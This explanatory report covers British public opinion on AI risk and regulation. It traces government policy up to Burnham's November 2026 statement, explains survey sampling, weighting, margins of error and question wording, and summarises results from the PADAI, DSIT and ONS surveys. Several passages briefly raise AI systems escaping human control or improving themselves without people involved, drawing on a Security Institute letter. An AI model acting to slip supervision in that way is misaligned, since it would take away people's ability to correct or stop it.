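# British public opinion on AI risk and regulation

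## What has Britain been deciding about AI, and who has asked the public?

Government departments, research institutes and polling companies have surveyed the British public about artificial intelligence (AI) since 2021, covering what people expect it to do for them, what they fear from it and how they want it governed. Early questions were mostly about data and how much people knew about AI. After the American company OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, pollsters asked more about jobs, new laws, trust in AI companies and whether AI might one day kill everybody.

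Government policy on AI changed more than once over the same years. Rishi Sunak's Conservative government called an international summit on the dangers of the most powerful systems. Keir Starmer's Labour government took office promising to regulate the companies that build them, then prioritised economic growth. Andy Burnham, who replaced Starmer in July 2026, wants the world's largest economies to agree on common principles first. Britain still has no legislative framework for these systems, as MPs on the cross-party Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee pointed out in *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026).

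### Terms that recur in the polls

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A handful of companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee distinguishes frontier AI from conventional tools by its generality, because one model can serve many purposes. Most of the developers have their headquarters in the United States or China, outside British jurisdiction. A model at the frontier in 2023 is well behind it in 2026, so polls with identical wording in those two years concern rather different models.

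Superintelligence is a hypothetical AI that exceeds human ability in nearly every intellectual task, but politicians use the word more loosely. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, said at Imperial College London in October 2026 that "we cross the threshold into the age of super intelligence" (Narayan, 2026, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*). A month earlier, more than 70 MPs and peers had asked Burnham to back a ban on superintelligence, but the government rejected a ban as the wrong approach, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026). Survey respondents may have heard the word in either sense.

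Extinction risk is the possibility that AI causes the death of all humans. It entered British politics in earnest in May 2023, when hundreds of researchers and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that ranked it with pandemics and nuclear war. Loss of control is a broader term for any case in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system, which could do great damage without killing everyone. It is easy to confuse the two in headlines, but a poll about one does not measure opinion on the other.

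Britain has so far relied on voluntary commitments, which companies can abandon without legal penalty, rather than binding regulation, which sets duties in law and penalises breaches. The AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests frontier models, has more than a hundred technical experts, according to Narayan, and about eight times the annual budget of its American counterpart, according to ABC News's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). It is not a regulator, and companies give it access voluntarily. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee warned that their goodwill does not guarantee access to a model before release, disclosure when something goes wrong, or action when the institute and the company disagree about whether a model is safe. Unless a poll question distinguishes a law from something much weaker, a respondent who says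 AI "should be regulated" could mean either.

### From ChatGPT to the end of the Starmer government

In February 2023 Sunak created the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which took charge of AI policy. In early November 2023 he hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where governments including those of the United States and China signed a declaration accepting that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm. Sunak launched the AI Safety Institute at the same time. Burnham, from the opposing party, credited him for it three years later.

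In its manifesto for the July 2024 general election, Labour promised to go further, with "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models" (quoted by Parker (2025) in *Great (public) expectations*). This would have covered a few developers, but not the many thousands of British firms that only use AI.

Labour won by a landslide, but the bill did not appear. In January 2025 Starmer published a plan to use AI to increase economic growth, and said that Britain would "test and understand AI before we regulate it". The following month the government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and focused it more on crime and national security. In December 2025 Liz Kendall, then the science secretary, told a parliamentary committee that there would be no "big all-encompassing bill" and that she preferred to regulate particular areas.

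Parker, who reports both remarks, is a critic of the policy and an associate director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body that wants stricter rules. She thinks the government was retreating from regulation. But Kendall rejected something broader than Labour had promised, since a law for a handful of developers need not be all-encompassing. The government neither kept the manifesto pledge nor formally withdrew it.

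Starmer announced in June 2026 that he would resign. Burnham, a former mayor of Greater Manchester, was the only candidate to succeed him as Labour leader, with nominations from 379 of the party's 403 MPs, and he became prime minister on 20 July 2026 (Lawless, 2026, *Andy Burnham becomes the UK's seventh prime minister in a decade*). There was no general election, so the 2024 manifesto remains the last set of promises about AI that the governing party put to a national vote.

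The new prime minister, Burnham, declared his priorities to be the cost of living, devolution to the regions and the funding of social care, not AI. But Ball (2026), in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*, judged that Burnham had reshaped technology policy within days. On 22 July he broke up DSIT. The Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government, took over AI strategy, public-sector use of AI and the AI Security Institute, and a new AI taskforce there was to drive the overall strategy. The business department took on science and innovation and added them to its name, while the culture department took on telecoms, online safety and the government's digital service. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) gives the details.

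DSIT ran the main government surveys, so its name is on years of published results even though the department no longer exists. The Cabinet Office did not say in its fact sheet who would run such surveys in future.

### Burnham's statement of 30 November 2026

By September AI had moved up Burnham's agenda. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he said he would use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of the world's largest economies, to seek a global agreement on AI, with Britain as an honest broker between the powers. Narayan, who by then attended cabinet, explained the reasoning in October, saying that developers release increasingly capable models for anyone to download and that no country can shut itself off from them. He also promised to "legislate wherever necessary", but did not name a bill.

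The fullest statement came on Monday 30 November, when Burnham appeared before the Liaison Committee, a panel of select committee chairs that questions the prime minister. Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, asked about companies that had begun using AI to improve AI "without humans in the loop". Burnham answered by reading from a letter the AI Security Institute had sent him the day before. According to the official transcript, the Liaison Committee's *Evidence from the Prime Minister* (2026), the institute believed that AI might gain new abilities faster than people learn to supervise and control it, and that serious harm could follow.

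The institute said it was "highly uncertain" about that judgement, and equally uncertain whether AI could come to build more capable AI with no human involvement, a process known as recursive self-improvement. Burnham went further, saying that this prospect had "come a lot closer in recent months". The Straits Times's *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), a Reuters story, attributes that phrase to the institute's letter, but the transcript shows that the words are Burnham's own. The institute was firmer in another sentence that Reuters took from the letter, writing that it had no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems.

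Burnham's central claim was that humans must remain in control of the technology. He set out four principles for an international agreement:

- People must be able to tell when an AI system is going wrong, and to step in.
- Developers must be open with governments and the public about the risks they know of, and must report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts must be able to check how developers manage those risks, perhaps from inside the companies' laboratories.
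- AI should be a force for good, with the benefits as large as possible and the models out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham hopes that G20 leaders will sign the result, which he calls the "Manchester Compact", at their summit in November 2027. He also announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). The word "extinction" does not appear in that announcement. He spoke about control, and told the MPs that he did not want to alarm anybody.

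The warning came just after a cyberattack had taken services at the Department for Work and Pensions offline, and Burnham told the committee that the attackers had used AI tools. He said organisations had reported more AI-assisted attacks to the National Cyber Security Centre in November than in the previous six months combined.

Byrne welcomed the principles and said they echoed his own committee's report, in an exchange reproduced in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). But his committee had asked for powers in British law, including a power to halt the deployment of a model, while Burnham was offering an agenda for negotiation. *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), an article in the trade publication Business Quarter, reported that when MPs asked about a dedicated AI bill, Burnham indicated that common international principles should come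 before further national legislation. It also reported that the government had set no timetable for a bill. Burnham did concede that governments might have to act before the 2027 summit. His compact also needs American agreement, and President Donald Trump had written in September that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

Burnham also found it "unbelievable" how quickly the salience of AI had grown since he took office in July. Salience is how high an issue ranks among the things people say matter to them, which is different from their opinion on the issue. A person can favour strict AI laws without considering AI when they vote. The Straits Times reported no figure behind Burnham's remark, and a prime minister who spends the weekend phoning the heads of AI companies is not well placed to judge the public salience of AI from his own impressions.

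### Who asks the public, and why

Government departments survey the public about AI because they have to plan. Their main instrument has been Public Attitudes to Data and AI (PADAI), a survey that repeats the same questions with new samples to track change, with four published waves from 2022 to 2024. Ministers want the public and businesses to take up AI, and distrust slows that down. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee likewise wrote that the country will gain the full benefit of AI only if individuals, businesses and public institutions trust it. DSIT was promoting AI while measuring attitudes to it, so it had reason to ask about the obstacles to adoption as well as the public's fears.

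Research institutes such as the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, survey the public to inform policy, and sometimes to change it. In late 2025 the Ada Lovelace Institute surveyed 1,928 adults only about the regulation of AI. Parker then used the answers to argue that the government was out of step with the public and that developers should have to show their products are safe before selling them. Even a careful survey can be used to support an argument, and the institute's interests show first in its choice of subject.

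Commercial polling companies such as YouGov and Ipsos ask the public about AI because a client pays them to or because a published poll advertises their work. Some clients are newspapers and broadcasters, which want a figure while a story is in the news. Others are technology firms, charities and campaign groups, many of which want evidence for a case they are already making. Clients often draft the questions themselves.

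Departments and institutes commonly hire the same companies to find respondents and collect answers for official and academic surveys, so a pollster's name on the results is a poor guide to who chose the questions.

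## How are the British surveys carried out, and how far can they be trusted?

National surveys on AI usually poll one or two thousand people to represent more than 50 million adults. How representative those people are depends mostly on how they came to take part. The wording of the questions can affect the results just as much.

### Probability samples

A probability sample starts from a list that covers nearly everyone. In Britain this is normally the Postcode Address File, the Post Office's list of addresses. DSIT (2026) used it for the Public Engagement Survey, which ran from November 2025 to March 2026, in the following steps:

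1. The survey team picked 83,694 addresses at random, spreading them across the regions.
2. It wrote to each address with login details for up to four people aged 16 or over, and sent reminders where not every adult had responded.
3. It enclosed paper questionnaires with the second reminder to some addresses, mainly in the most deprived areas and where it expected all the residents to be 65 or over. Anyone else could ask for one.
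4. It received 32,175 completed questionnaires and removed 1,477 after quality checks, leaving 30,698 people.

Analysts then normally weight the answers, counting some people's more than others', so that the sample matches the population on characteristics such as age and region.

Only about 21% of the adults at the sampled addresses took part. If the rest think differently about AI from respondents of the same age and region, the result will be wrong however large the sample. But probability samples have generally proved less biased than opt-in samples, even when few people respond, because nobody can volunteer for them.

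British Social Attitudes, an annual survey by the National Centre for Social Research (NatCen), has used the same address list since 1993, according to NatCen's *Technical Details* (2026). It covers only private households, which leaves out people in care homes and prisons. The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute also used random sampling for their two joint surveys on AI. Modhvadia explains in *How do people feel about AI?* that the national averages in the first survey hid some groups' views. For the second, the institutes took a national sample of 3,513 from NatCen's panel and boosted the numbers of people with low incomes, few digital skills, or Asian or Black backgrounds.

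### Opt-in panels

Recruiting people by letter and reminder takes months, but a polling company with an opt-in panel can finish in days because its panel members have already agreed to take surveys. The company cannot know how likely any given adult was to be on the panel, so it tries to make the sample resemble the country by other means.

For the fourth wave of PADAI, the government's tracker, the research company Savanta got its online respondents from a supplier called Cint, according to DSIT's *Public attitudes to data and AI* (2024). Savanta set quotas, or target numbers, for age, gender, ethnicity, region and social grade. Once a quota is full, the company turns away further people in that group.

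Weighting corrects imbalances that the quotas leave. Suppose that 300 people in a sample of 1,000 are over 55, but a sample that matched the population would have 400. Each of them then counts as 1.33 people, and each younger person as 0.86. If 70% of the older group and 50% of the younger group favour a new law, the raw result is 56% and the weighted result is 58%. Correcting for age can upset the balance between regions, so the software adjusts each characteristic in turn and repeats the process until they all match the population figures.

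Some of these corrections are large. Savanta interviewed 530 people in Northern Ireland so that DSIT could report on them separately, but they count as only 137 people in the UK total.

Weighting works only if the panel members in each group resemble the people in that group who never joined. That is doubtful for surveys about AI. A 70-year-old who answers online surveys for a polling company is probably more at ease with computers than most people of that age, and weighting by age or region will not correct for this.

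Opt-in panels also attract people who answer dishonestly. In March 2026 the Bible Society withdrew a report that had found a rise in churchgoing, especially among the young, after YouGov discovered fraudulent respondents in its 2024 survey for the charity. According to Research Live's *YouGov church attendance report withdrawn due to fraudulent responses*, YouGov had failed to apply some of its checks properly and said the fraud was enough to change the main result by a few points. In the British Social Attitudes survey, by contrast, the share of 18- to 34-year-olds who were Christian churchgoers fell from 8% in 2018 to 6% in 2024, Pew Research Center noted.

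YouGov explained that false answers distort results most in groups with few genuine panel members, and that its survey was especially vulnerable because it had set quotas for combinations of age and ethnicity. PADAI also had quotas of that kind, which is a reason to be careful with its figures for small groups, though not evidence of fraud. A few percentage points of false answers also matter far more to a result of 5% than to one of 60%.

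### People with few digital skills

Online samples leave out people who do not use the internet, most of whom are old. DSIT found that 95% of adults had used the internet in the previous three months, but only 78% of those aged 75 to 84 and 46% of those aged 85 or over. Online samples also miss the many internet users who would never sign up to a panel.

For PADAI, Savanta therefore telephoned about 200 people in each wave. To qualify for the fourth wave, people had to meet at least three of five conditions, such as not using email much or finding smartphones difficult. DSIT reported their answers separately, so its percentages for "UK adults" come only from the online sample. It advised caution in comparing the two groups, because people may answer a question differently when they hear it than when they read it.

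The paper form of the Public Engagement Survey does more to solve the problem, because the 3,600 people who filled it in are included in the national results. But DSIT left some complicated questions off the form, mostly about how people had used AI, so the results for those questions cover only people who answered online.

### The margin of error

Even a perfect random sample will differ a little from the population by chance. The usual measure of this is the margin of error:

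margin of error = 1.96 × √( p(1 − p) / n )

Here p is the share of people who gave a particular answer, as a decimal, and n is the number of people asked. The figure 1.96 sets the confidence level at 95%, which means that if researchers repeated the survey many times, about 95% of the ranges they calculated would contain the true value.

The margin of error is widest when p is 0.5. For a poll of 1,287 people, it is 1.96 × √(0.25/1,287), or about 2.7 percentage points, so a result of 50% means roughly 47% to 53%. If 200 of those people vote for one party, the margin for that party's voters is about 6.9 points. To halve a margin, a pollster has to interview four times as many people.

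A difference between two poll results has a larger margin of error than either result alone. A change of less than about 3.9 points between two separate polls of 1,287 people could easily be due to chance. For a gap between two parties with 200 voters each, the threshold is nearly 10 points. Anyone who checks 20 such comparisons should expect about one to exceed its threshold by chance.

Weighting generally widens the margin of error, because the result depends more on respondents whose weight is above one. A standard approximation of the effective sample size divides the square of the sum of the weights by the sum of their squares. For the 4,947 online interviews in the fourth wave of PADAI, the regional figures that DSIT published would alone reduce the effective size to about 4,350, and the other weights would lower it further. If weighting cut the effective size of the 1,287 sample to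 990, its margin would grow from 2.7 to 3.1 points. The same proportional loss would make the margin for the 200 party voters 7.9 points.

Pollsters often publish a margin of error that makes no allowance for weighting anyway. Freshwater Strategy gave the unadjusted margin of 2.8 points for an online poll of 1,249 people, reported in City AM's *Donations row ‘reflects problem in Reform UK’, voters say* (2026).

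The formula is only a guide for an opt-in panel. It assumes random selection and measures only chance error, not errors caused by who joins the panel, dishonest answers or question wording. Interviewing more people reduces only the chance error.

Elections give some idea of how large the total error can be. Under the British Polling Council's *Overview Of The Rules Of Disclosure*, companies that publish voting-intention polls must state that, based on the past accuracy of polls, there is a 9 in 10 chance that a party's true support is within 4 points of the estimate. For a sample of 1,287 people, chance alone would give a margin of error of at most 2.3 points at the same level of confidence. No election reveals how many Britons fear AI, so pollsters cannot check those estimates in the same way.

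### How wording changes the answer

People tend to agree with a statement put to them, particularly if they have no firm opinion. More people will usually say the rules on AI are too weak when asked "Do you agree or disagree that the rules on AI are too weak?" than when asked "Are the rules on AI too weak, too strict or about right?"

YouGov tested the effect of question wording by giving random thirds of a British sample different questions about help for Ukraine. One group was asked whether they agreed or disagreed that the government was not doing enough, and 24% agreed. Another was offered "too little", "too much" and "about the right amount", and 17% chose "too little". YouGov attributed the difference to people's tendency to agree with statements, although the middle option may also have drawn some people away from "too little".

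Putting a reason into the statement had a larger effect. In another YouGov experiment, 38% agreed that Britain should leave the European Convention on Human Rights so that it could better control its borders. Only 20% wanted to leave when a neutral question asked them to choose between leaving and staying. The neutral question also dropped the agree/disagree format, so the reason may not account for the whole 18-point gap. YouGov chose the convention because few people have strong views on it. The same is probably true of AI law, so polls on it are likely to be sensitive to wording too.

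Preambles can work in the same way. "Some scientists warn that AI could wipe out humanity. How worried are you?" will produce more worry than the same question after a sentence about AI finding tumours. A neutral preamble has a milder effect. In the Public Engagement Survey, DSIT rightly asked people how much they knew about AI before giving them a definition, because the definition would have affected their answers. A poll that explains superintelligence before asking about it measures what people think just after reading the explanation. That can be useful, but most people in the country have not read the explanation, so the result does not show the current state of public opinion.

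Lists produce higher figures than open questions. When people answer "What, if anything, worries you about AI?" in their own words, they write down the one or two things that come to mind. If they see a dozen worries and can tick as many as they like, they will tick several that they might never have thought of. DSIT used such a list, with items ranging from inaccurate information to job losses. A tick shows that a person recognises a worry, but not that they think about it often, and few people will report a worry that is not on the list.

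Many people have no opinion on AI policy, and a "don't know" option lets them say so. Suppose 40% support a new regulator, 20% oppose it and 40% don't know. If the pollster leaves out the last group, support becomes 67% and opposition 33%. Removing the option from the questionnaire has a less predictable effect, because people have to guess or pick whatever sounds sensible. This is one reason estimates of how many Britons expect AI to cause human extinction vary widely.

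Most questions about regulation don't include a trade-off. Few people will answer no to "Should companies have to prove that an AI model is safe before they release it?" Some would change their minds if the question added "even if new models reached Britain a year later than other countries". Both versions are reasonable, but answers to the first show only that people like the aim, not how they would choose if safety and speed conflicted.

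### Great Britain or the United Kingdom

Great Britain means England, Scotland and Wales, while the United Kingdom also includes Northern Ireland. Political pollsters often leave Northern Ireland out because it has different parties, and a separate sample can take better account of its politics. LucidTalk, for example, balances its Northern Ireland panel by community background (NEA, *NI Attitudinal Poll*, 2025). Northern Ireland also has its own academic survey, which includes a section on AI (ARK, *Northern Ireland Life and Times Survey 2025 Questionnaire*, 2026).

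Whether a survey covers Great Britain or the whole UK makes little difference to a national figure. Northern Ireland has about 3% of UK adults, so even if their answers differed from everyone else's by 20 points, including them would change the total by about half a point. Changes in a survey's coverage over time matter more. British Social Attitudes covered adults aged 18 and over in Great Britain until 2024, when it switched to people aged 16 and over in the UK. The Ada Lovelace and Turing institutes also switched from a British sample to a UK one between their two surveys.

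### Commissioned polls and the disclosure rules

Most of the well-known polling companies belong to the British Polling Council, a voluntary body founded in 2004. When a member's poll becomes public, the company must name the client and give the dates, the method, the sample size and the population covered. Within two working days it must also publish its full tables, or supply them on request, with the exact questions in the order people saw them and the numbers before and after weighting.

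A client may keep a private poll secret, but once it publishes some of the results, the pollster must also release any others that cover the same topic or cast doubt on the published ones.

The British Polling Council does not judge the quality of polls. According to its *Making A Complaint*, it has no remit over question wording or sampling, and it forbids members to present their membership as a mark of quality.

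The council's rules also depend on honest clients and careful pollsters. In September 2026 Channel 4 News reported that Reform UK had commissioned three polls from the pollster JL Partners, and that undercover journalists posing as a rich American donor had paid for them. Two newspapers had covered the results without knowing who had commissioned or paid for the polls. According to Research Live's *News report on Reform donations prompts polling questions* (2026), the council said its rules had clearly been breached. JL Partners replied that it had believed a philanthropist's family office was paying, and it stood by the accuracy of the polls. Reform denied wrongdoing.

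An accurate poll can still give a partial picture. Alastair McCapra, who heads the Chartered Institute of Public Relations, wrote in The House's *The cost of concealment* (2026) that clients are entitled to lead with their strongest finding, provided that they say who they are. A reader of a commissioned poll on AI should therefore check the tables as well as the press release, and read the question along with the ones before it. People may answer a question about banning superintelligence differently if five questions about disasters came first. The reader should also check whether "support" combines "strongly support" and "somewhat support", and whether a client with different interests, or no stake in the issue, has found anything similar.

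The tables also show how many people a percentage is based on. A Labour by-election advertisement used a poll that put Reform on 30% and Labour on 27%. Full Fact's *Poll quoted in Labour by-election ad* traced those figures to 62 likely voters, too few to show which party was ahead.

### Interviews with volunteers

In April 2026 YouGov had an AI system interview 1,263 members of its British panel about AI. The system asked them to imagine speaking to the heads of the biggest AI companies, then chose follow-up questions based on their answers, with a maximum of 12 questions.

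YouGov stated that the participants had opted in and were not nationally representative, yet its article still refers to what "22% of UK adults" said about healthcare and public services. The figure is 22% of the people who agreed to discuss AI with an AI, which leaves out people who dislike the technology too much to talk to it or who find the subject dull.

The percentages also measure how many people raised a topic, which depends partly on the follow-up questions. Someone who never mentioned regulation may still want it. The interviews are more useful for learning people's reasons in their own words, which a tick-box survey cannot collect.

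## What have the government's own surveys found?

The longest government series on AI is PADAI, a tracker survey that Savanta ran with an opt-in panel and a small telephone sample. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), a government unit that later became part of DSIT, started it in December 2021, almost a year before the release of ChatGPT. Most questions in the first report, CDEI's *Public Attitudes to Data and AI Tracker Survey* (2022), were about personal data. The third wave gave more space to AI.

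| Wave | Online fieldwork | Online interviews | Telephone interviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29 November to 20 December 2021 | 4,250 | 200 |
| 2 | 27 June to 18 July 2022 | 4,320 | 200 |
| 3 | 11 to 23 August 2023 | 4,225 | 209 |
| 4 | 15 July to 16 August 2024 | 4,947 | 200 |

The telephone interviews took place at about the same times, though the first set continued until mid-January 2022. CDEI originally counted 4,257 online interviews in the first wave, including seven with people whose age was recorded as 100. Later reports give 4,250, presumably because the analysts dropped those seven.

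DSIT still referred to future waves when it published the fourth report in December 2024. It is unclear whether it carried out a fifth.

### What changed between 2022 and 2024

The table below shows answers to the main AI questions that PADAI repeated, as percentages of the online sample. The single-word figures are instead percentages of people who had heard of AI and gave a valid answer. A dash means the reports give no comparable figure.

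| | Dec 2021 | Summer 2022 | Aug 2023 | Summer 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Had heard of AI | 90 | 89 | 95 | 96 |
| Could explain it at least partly | 63 | 56 | 66 | 71 |
| Chose "scary" as their word for AI | – | 9 | 12 | 14 |
| Chose "worried" | – | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| Chose "robot" | – | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| Expected AI to be good for healthcare | – | 57 | 51 | 52 |
| Expected AI to be bad for job opportunities for people like them | – | 34 | 43 | 40 |
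| Expected AI to be bad for society (0 to 3 out of 10) | – | 20 | 25 | – |

People became more familiar with AI between 2022 and 2024, and more of them described it in fearful words. "Scary" was the most common word throughout. People's expectations worsened between 2022 and 2023, then stayed much the same in 2024 on the questions that can be compared.

The figures for understanding are self-reported and probably too high. In 2024, 71% told DSIT they could explain AI at least partly, but 71% also said they knew little or nothing about how data is used to train it. In the first wave, CDEI tested whether people overstated their understanding by asking about "neural turbines", a term it had made up. Men, Londoners and people under 45 were more likely than others to say they understood it.

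In the government's Public Attitudes to Data and AI (PADAI) survey, the share of people who could explain AI fell by seven points between December 2021 and the summer of 2022. Few people are likely to have forgotten what AI was, and the fall is too large to be explained by chance. The two samples probably differed in some way that the weighting did not correct, which is a reason to be careful with other PADAI changes of five or six points.

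The growth in pessimism between 2022 and 2023 is easier to believe because it appears in several questions, including some that the table leaves out. The share who expected AI to make day-to-day tasks easier fell from 59% to 52%, and the share who expected it to improve job opportunities for people like them fell from 33% to 22%. In 2022 people were evenly split on whether AI would make society fairer, but by 2023 pessimists outnumbered optimists by 31% to 22%.

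A more pessimistic sample could have produced all these changes. But the 2023 sample also contained more people who said they could explain AI, and DSIT found that such people were more likely to expect AI to have a good effect on society. That difference should have made the results more optimistic. ChatGPT was also released between the two waves, which gave people an obvious reason to reconsider their views.

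### One word for AI

PADAI asked every respondent who had heard of AI to type the one word that best represented how they felt about it. Because respondents had no list to choose from, their answers are better evidence of what came to mind than the answers to most of the survey's other questions.

In December 2021 many people wrote "robots", "computers" or "future", along with "worry" and "scary". By 2023 "robots" had become less common, and the top three words were "scary" (423 mentions), "worry" (240) and "unsure" (209). The most common clearly positive words, "excited" and "good", had 53 mentions each.

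In 2024 "good" rose to 116 mentions, although there were slightly fewer valid answers, so positive words were spreading as well as fearful ones. DSIT thought the decline of "robot" might show people moving from sensational ideas of AI to more realistic ones, since many had now used a chatbot. That may be right, but the more realistic ideas evidently did not make people less afraid.

In 2023, even people who expected AI to be good for society often answered "scary". The word had 53 mentions in this group, compared with 42 for "interest" and 37 for "future". Among those who expected AI to be bad for society, 140 wrote "scary", more than twice as many as wrote any other word.

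### Why so many answers are neutral

From 2022, PADAI asked people to score AI's overall effect on society from 0, very negative, to 10, very positive. In both 2022 and 2023, 58% gave a score the analysts counted as neutral. The share giving a positive score fell from 16% to 14%.

Much of this neutrality comes from the analysts' decision to count every score from 4 to 7 as neutral, although somebody who gives AI 7 out of 10 probably expects it to do more good than harm. The grouping also made public opinion look more negative than the scores were, because a 3 counted as negative while a 7, which is equally far from the scale's midpoint of 5, counted as neutral.

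For the fourth wave DSIT counted only 5 as neutral, 0 to 4 as negative and 6 to 10 as positive. The results looked very different:

| Expected effect of AI, 2024 | Positive | Neutral | Negative | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On society | 43% | 20% | 33% | 4% |
| On the respondent personally | 39% | 23% | 29% | 8% |

The new grouping is fairer, but it means the results can't be compared directly with earlier ones. In 2023 pessimists outnumbered optimists by 25% to 14%, and in 2024 optimists outnumbered pessimists by 43% to 33%. The change in grouping could account for this entire apparent shift towards optimism. DSIT explained the change only in a footnote. The question about people's own lives was new in 2024, so it has no earlier figure.

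Some of the neutrality is genuine. In the second wave, many of the single words people gave expressed ambivalence or a lack of knowledge, which CDEI thought partly explained the neutral scores. But respondents also had to give one score for everything AI might do, so a person who expects better cancer diagnosis and fewer jobs may well choose 5 or 6 despite having strong views about both.

### The risks and benefits people chose

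In August 2023 DSIT told people that some had suggested AI might pose risks to society, and asked them to choose up to three of the greatest from a list. The results included:

- loss of jobs, 45%
- loss of human creativity and problem-solving skills, 35%
- humans losing control over AI, 34%
- use of AI for cybercrime and terrorism, 23%
- decisions that humans cannot understand or explain, 23%
- bias that leads to unfair outcomes, 14%

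Before ChatGPT, bias and unexplained decisions were central to official work on AI, and CDEI's mission was largely about these problems. The public was more worried about jobs and about people losing skills or control.

In 2024, people were most hopeful about AI's use in monitoring climate change, where 54% expected it to have a positive effect, followed by healthcare. They were least hopeful about online news, where 44% thought AI would make information less trustworthy, and about jobs. Climate monitoring and online news were new to the list, so their results can't be compared with earlier years.

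### People with few digital skills

The largest changes in PADAI are in its telephone interviews, though the samples are very small. Among people with few digital skills, 64% had heard of AI in 2022, 76% in 2023 and 85% in 2024. Most of those who had heard of it still could not explain it.

According to DSIT, the share of people aware of AI who expected it to have a negative effect on society rose from 3% in 2022 to 38% in 2023. Concern probably grew, but so large a jump may be partly due to the difficulty of recruiting similar people for each wave of the survey.

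In 2024, with the new grouping, 43% of them expected AI to have a positive effect on society and 34% a negative one, almost the same as the online sample. They were much gloomier about their own lives, with 17% expecting a positive effect, 51% a negative one, and one in five giving the lowest possible score of 0. Only 77 people answered these questions, so the margin of error is about 11 points, but the gap between the two answers is far larger. Many people who struggle with smartphones and online banking seem to think AI will help the country but leave them worse off.

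DSIT also noted that optimism about society in this group had been 64% in 2022. The earlier report had classed 68% of the group as neutral and 3% as negative, so at most 29% can have counted as positive at the time. DSIT must have recalculated the figure using the wider definition of "positive". If so, the fall from 64% to 43% is a fair comparison, and the only one the reports allow between views on society in 2022 and 2024. The reports don't include a recalculated figure for the online sample, where it would be far more useful.

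### The DSIT Public Engagement Survey

The Public Engagement Survey of November 2025 to March 2026 is much better evidence of national opinion than PADAI because DSIT used a large random sample. It found that 97% of adults were aware of AI and that 59% had used generative AI (which produces text, images or other content) in the previous three months. Among users who answered online, 35% used it at least once a day.

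Most people recognised several risks from a list:

| Risk of AI | Share who chose it |
|---|---|
| Inaccurate information | 74% |
| Loss of privacy and security | 69% |
| Spread of false or misleading information | 64% |
| Loss of jobs | 63% |
| Intentionally misleading images or videos | 62% |
| Harm to people's ability to think creatively or critically | 57% |

Only 3% of respondents had no concerns. They agreed less about the benefits. The most popular were easier access to information or advice (47%) and freeing up people's time (45%), while 11% saw no benefits to society. Many people apparently think AI makes answers easier to get but less reliable, since information is at the top of the lists of both benefits and concerns.

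DSIT again asked for a score for AI's effect on society, this time from 1 to 10. Most people (58%) gave a score between 4 and 7, and 20% gave a 5, the most common score. A scale from 1 to 10 has no middle number, and many people who want to be neutral will choose 5, although it is slightly on the negative side. At the extremes, 8% gave the lowest score and 2% the highest.

Large majorities agreed that government legislation was needed to make AI systems safer (80%), to make their development more transparent (78%), to stop AI replacing jobs (71%) and to reduce bias (71%). These were agree/disagree questions that mentioned no drawbacks to legislation, so the results probably overstate how firmly people hold these views.

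DSIT warned readers not to compare the survey directly with the Participation Survey, which the culture department had used to measure internet access and digital skills until 2024/25. It said that the methods and question design had changed too much. The warning did not refer to PADAI. DSIT published no trends of its own because this was the survey's first year.

The same reasons apply even more strongly to PADAI. The 58% with middling scores matches PADAI's figure for 2022 and 2023, but the scales differ, so the match proves nothing. The share who named job losses rose from 45% in 2023 to 63%, but this doesn't show that more people were worried. PADAI let people choose at most three risks, while people in the newer survey chose nearly four on average from the six in the table alone.

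Comparing PADAI with the Public Engagement Survey could be misleading, as in the case of chatbot use. In the summer of 2024, 60% of PADAI's online sample said they had used a chatbot in the previous three months. More than a year later, 56% of adults in the Public Engagement Survey had used AI that produces human-like text. Use is very unlikely to have fallen over that period. More plausibly, PADAI's panel members were keener on technology than the average adult, although the surveys also worded the question differently.

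### The Office for National Statistics

The best official evidence of change in public opinion comes from the Office for National Statistics (ONS). Since November 2023, its Opinions and Lifestyle Survey has included a question on whether people expect AI to benefit them. The ONS selects people aged 16 and over in Great Britain at random from those who completed an earlier ONS survey, so anyone who refused that survey is excluded. About 40% of those selected respond.

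The ONS surveyed 3,308 people in August 2025 (ONS, 2025) and 3,510 in June 2026. The table gives the percentages for the two questions about AI in general that it asked both times. A dash means the bulletins give no figure.

| | Nov 2023 | Aug 2024 | Aug 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agree that AI will benefit them | 38 | – | 41 | 36 |
| Neither agree nor disagree | 47 | – | 39 | 37 |
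| Disagree | 14 | – | 20 | 27 |
| Think AI has more risks than benefits | 26 | 25 | – | 38 |
| Don't know whether it has more risks or benefits | 12 | 10 | – | 5 |

The share who expect no personal benefit almost doubled in under three years, while the share who expect a benefit hardly changed. Neutral answers fell by about as much as pessimistic ones rose. Each round of the survey has different respondents, so it cannot show who changed their mind, but the simplest explanation is that many undecided people have turned against AI. In June 2026, 43% still thought that the risks and benefits were equal, and only 13% thought that the benefits were greater.

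People see a short definition of AI before they answer, and ONS has changed it several times. For instance, it added self-driving vehicles to the examples in November 2024 and rewrote the opening in August 2025. Both changes came between the two most recent readings on risks and benefits. They could have affected the results a little, but are unlikely to explain a rise of 13 points.

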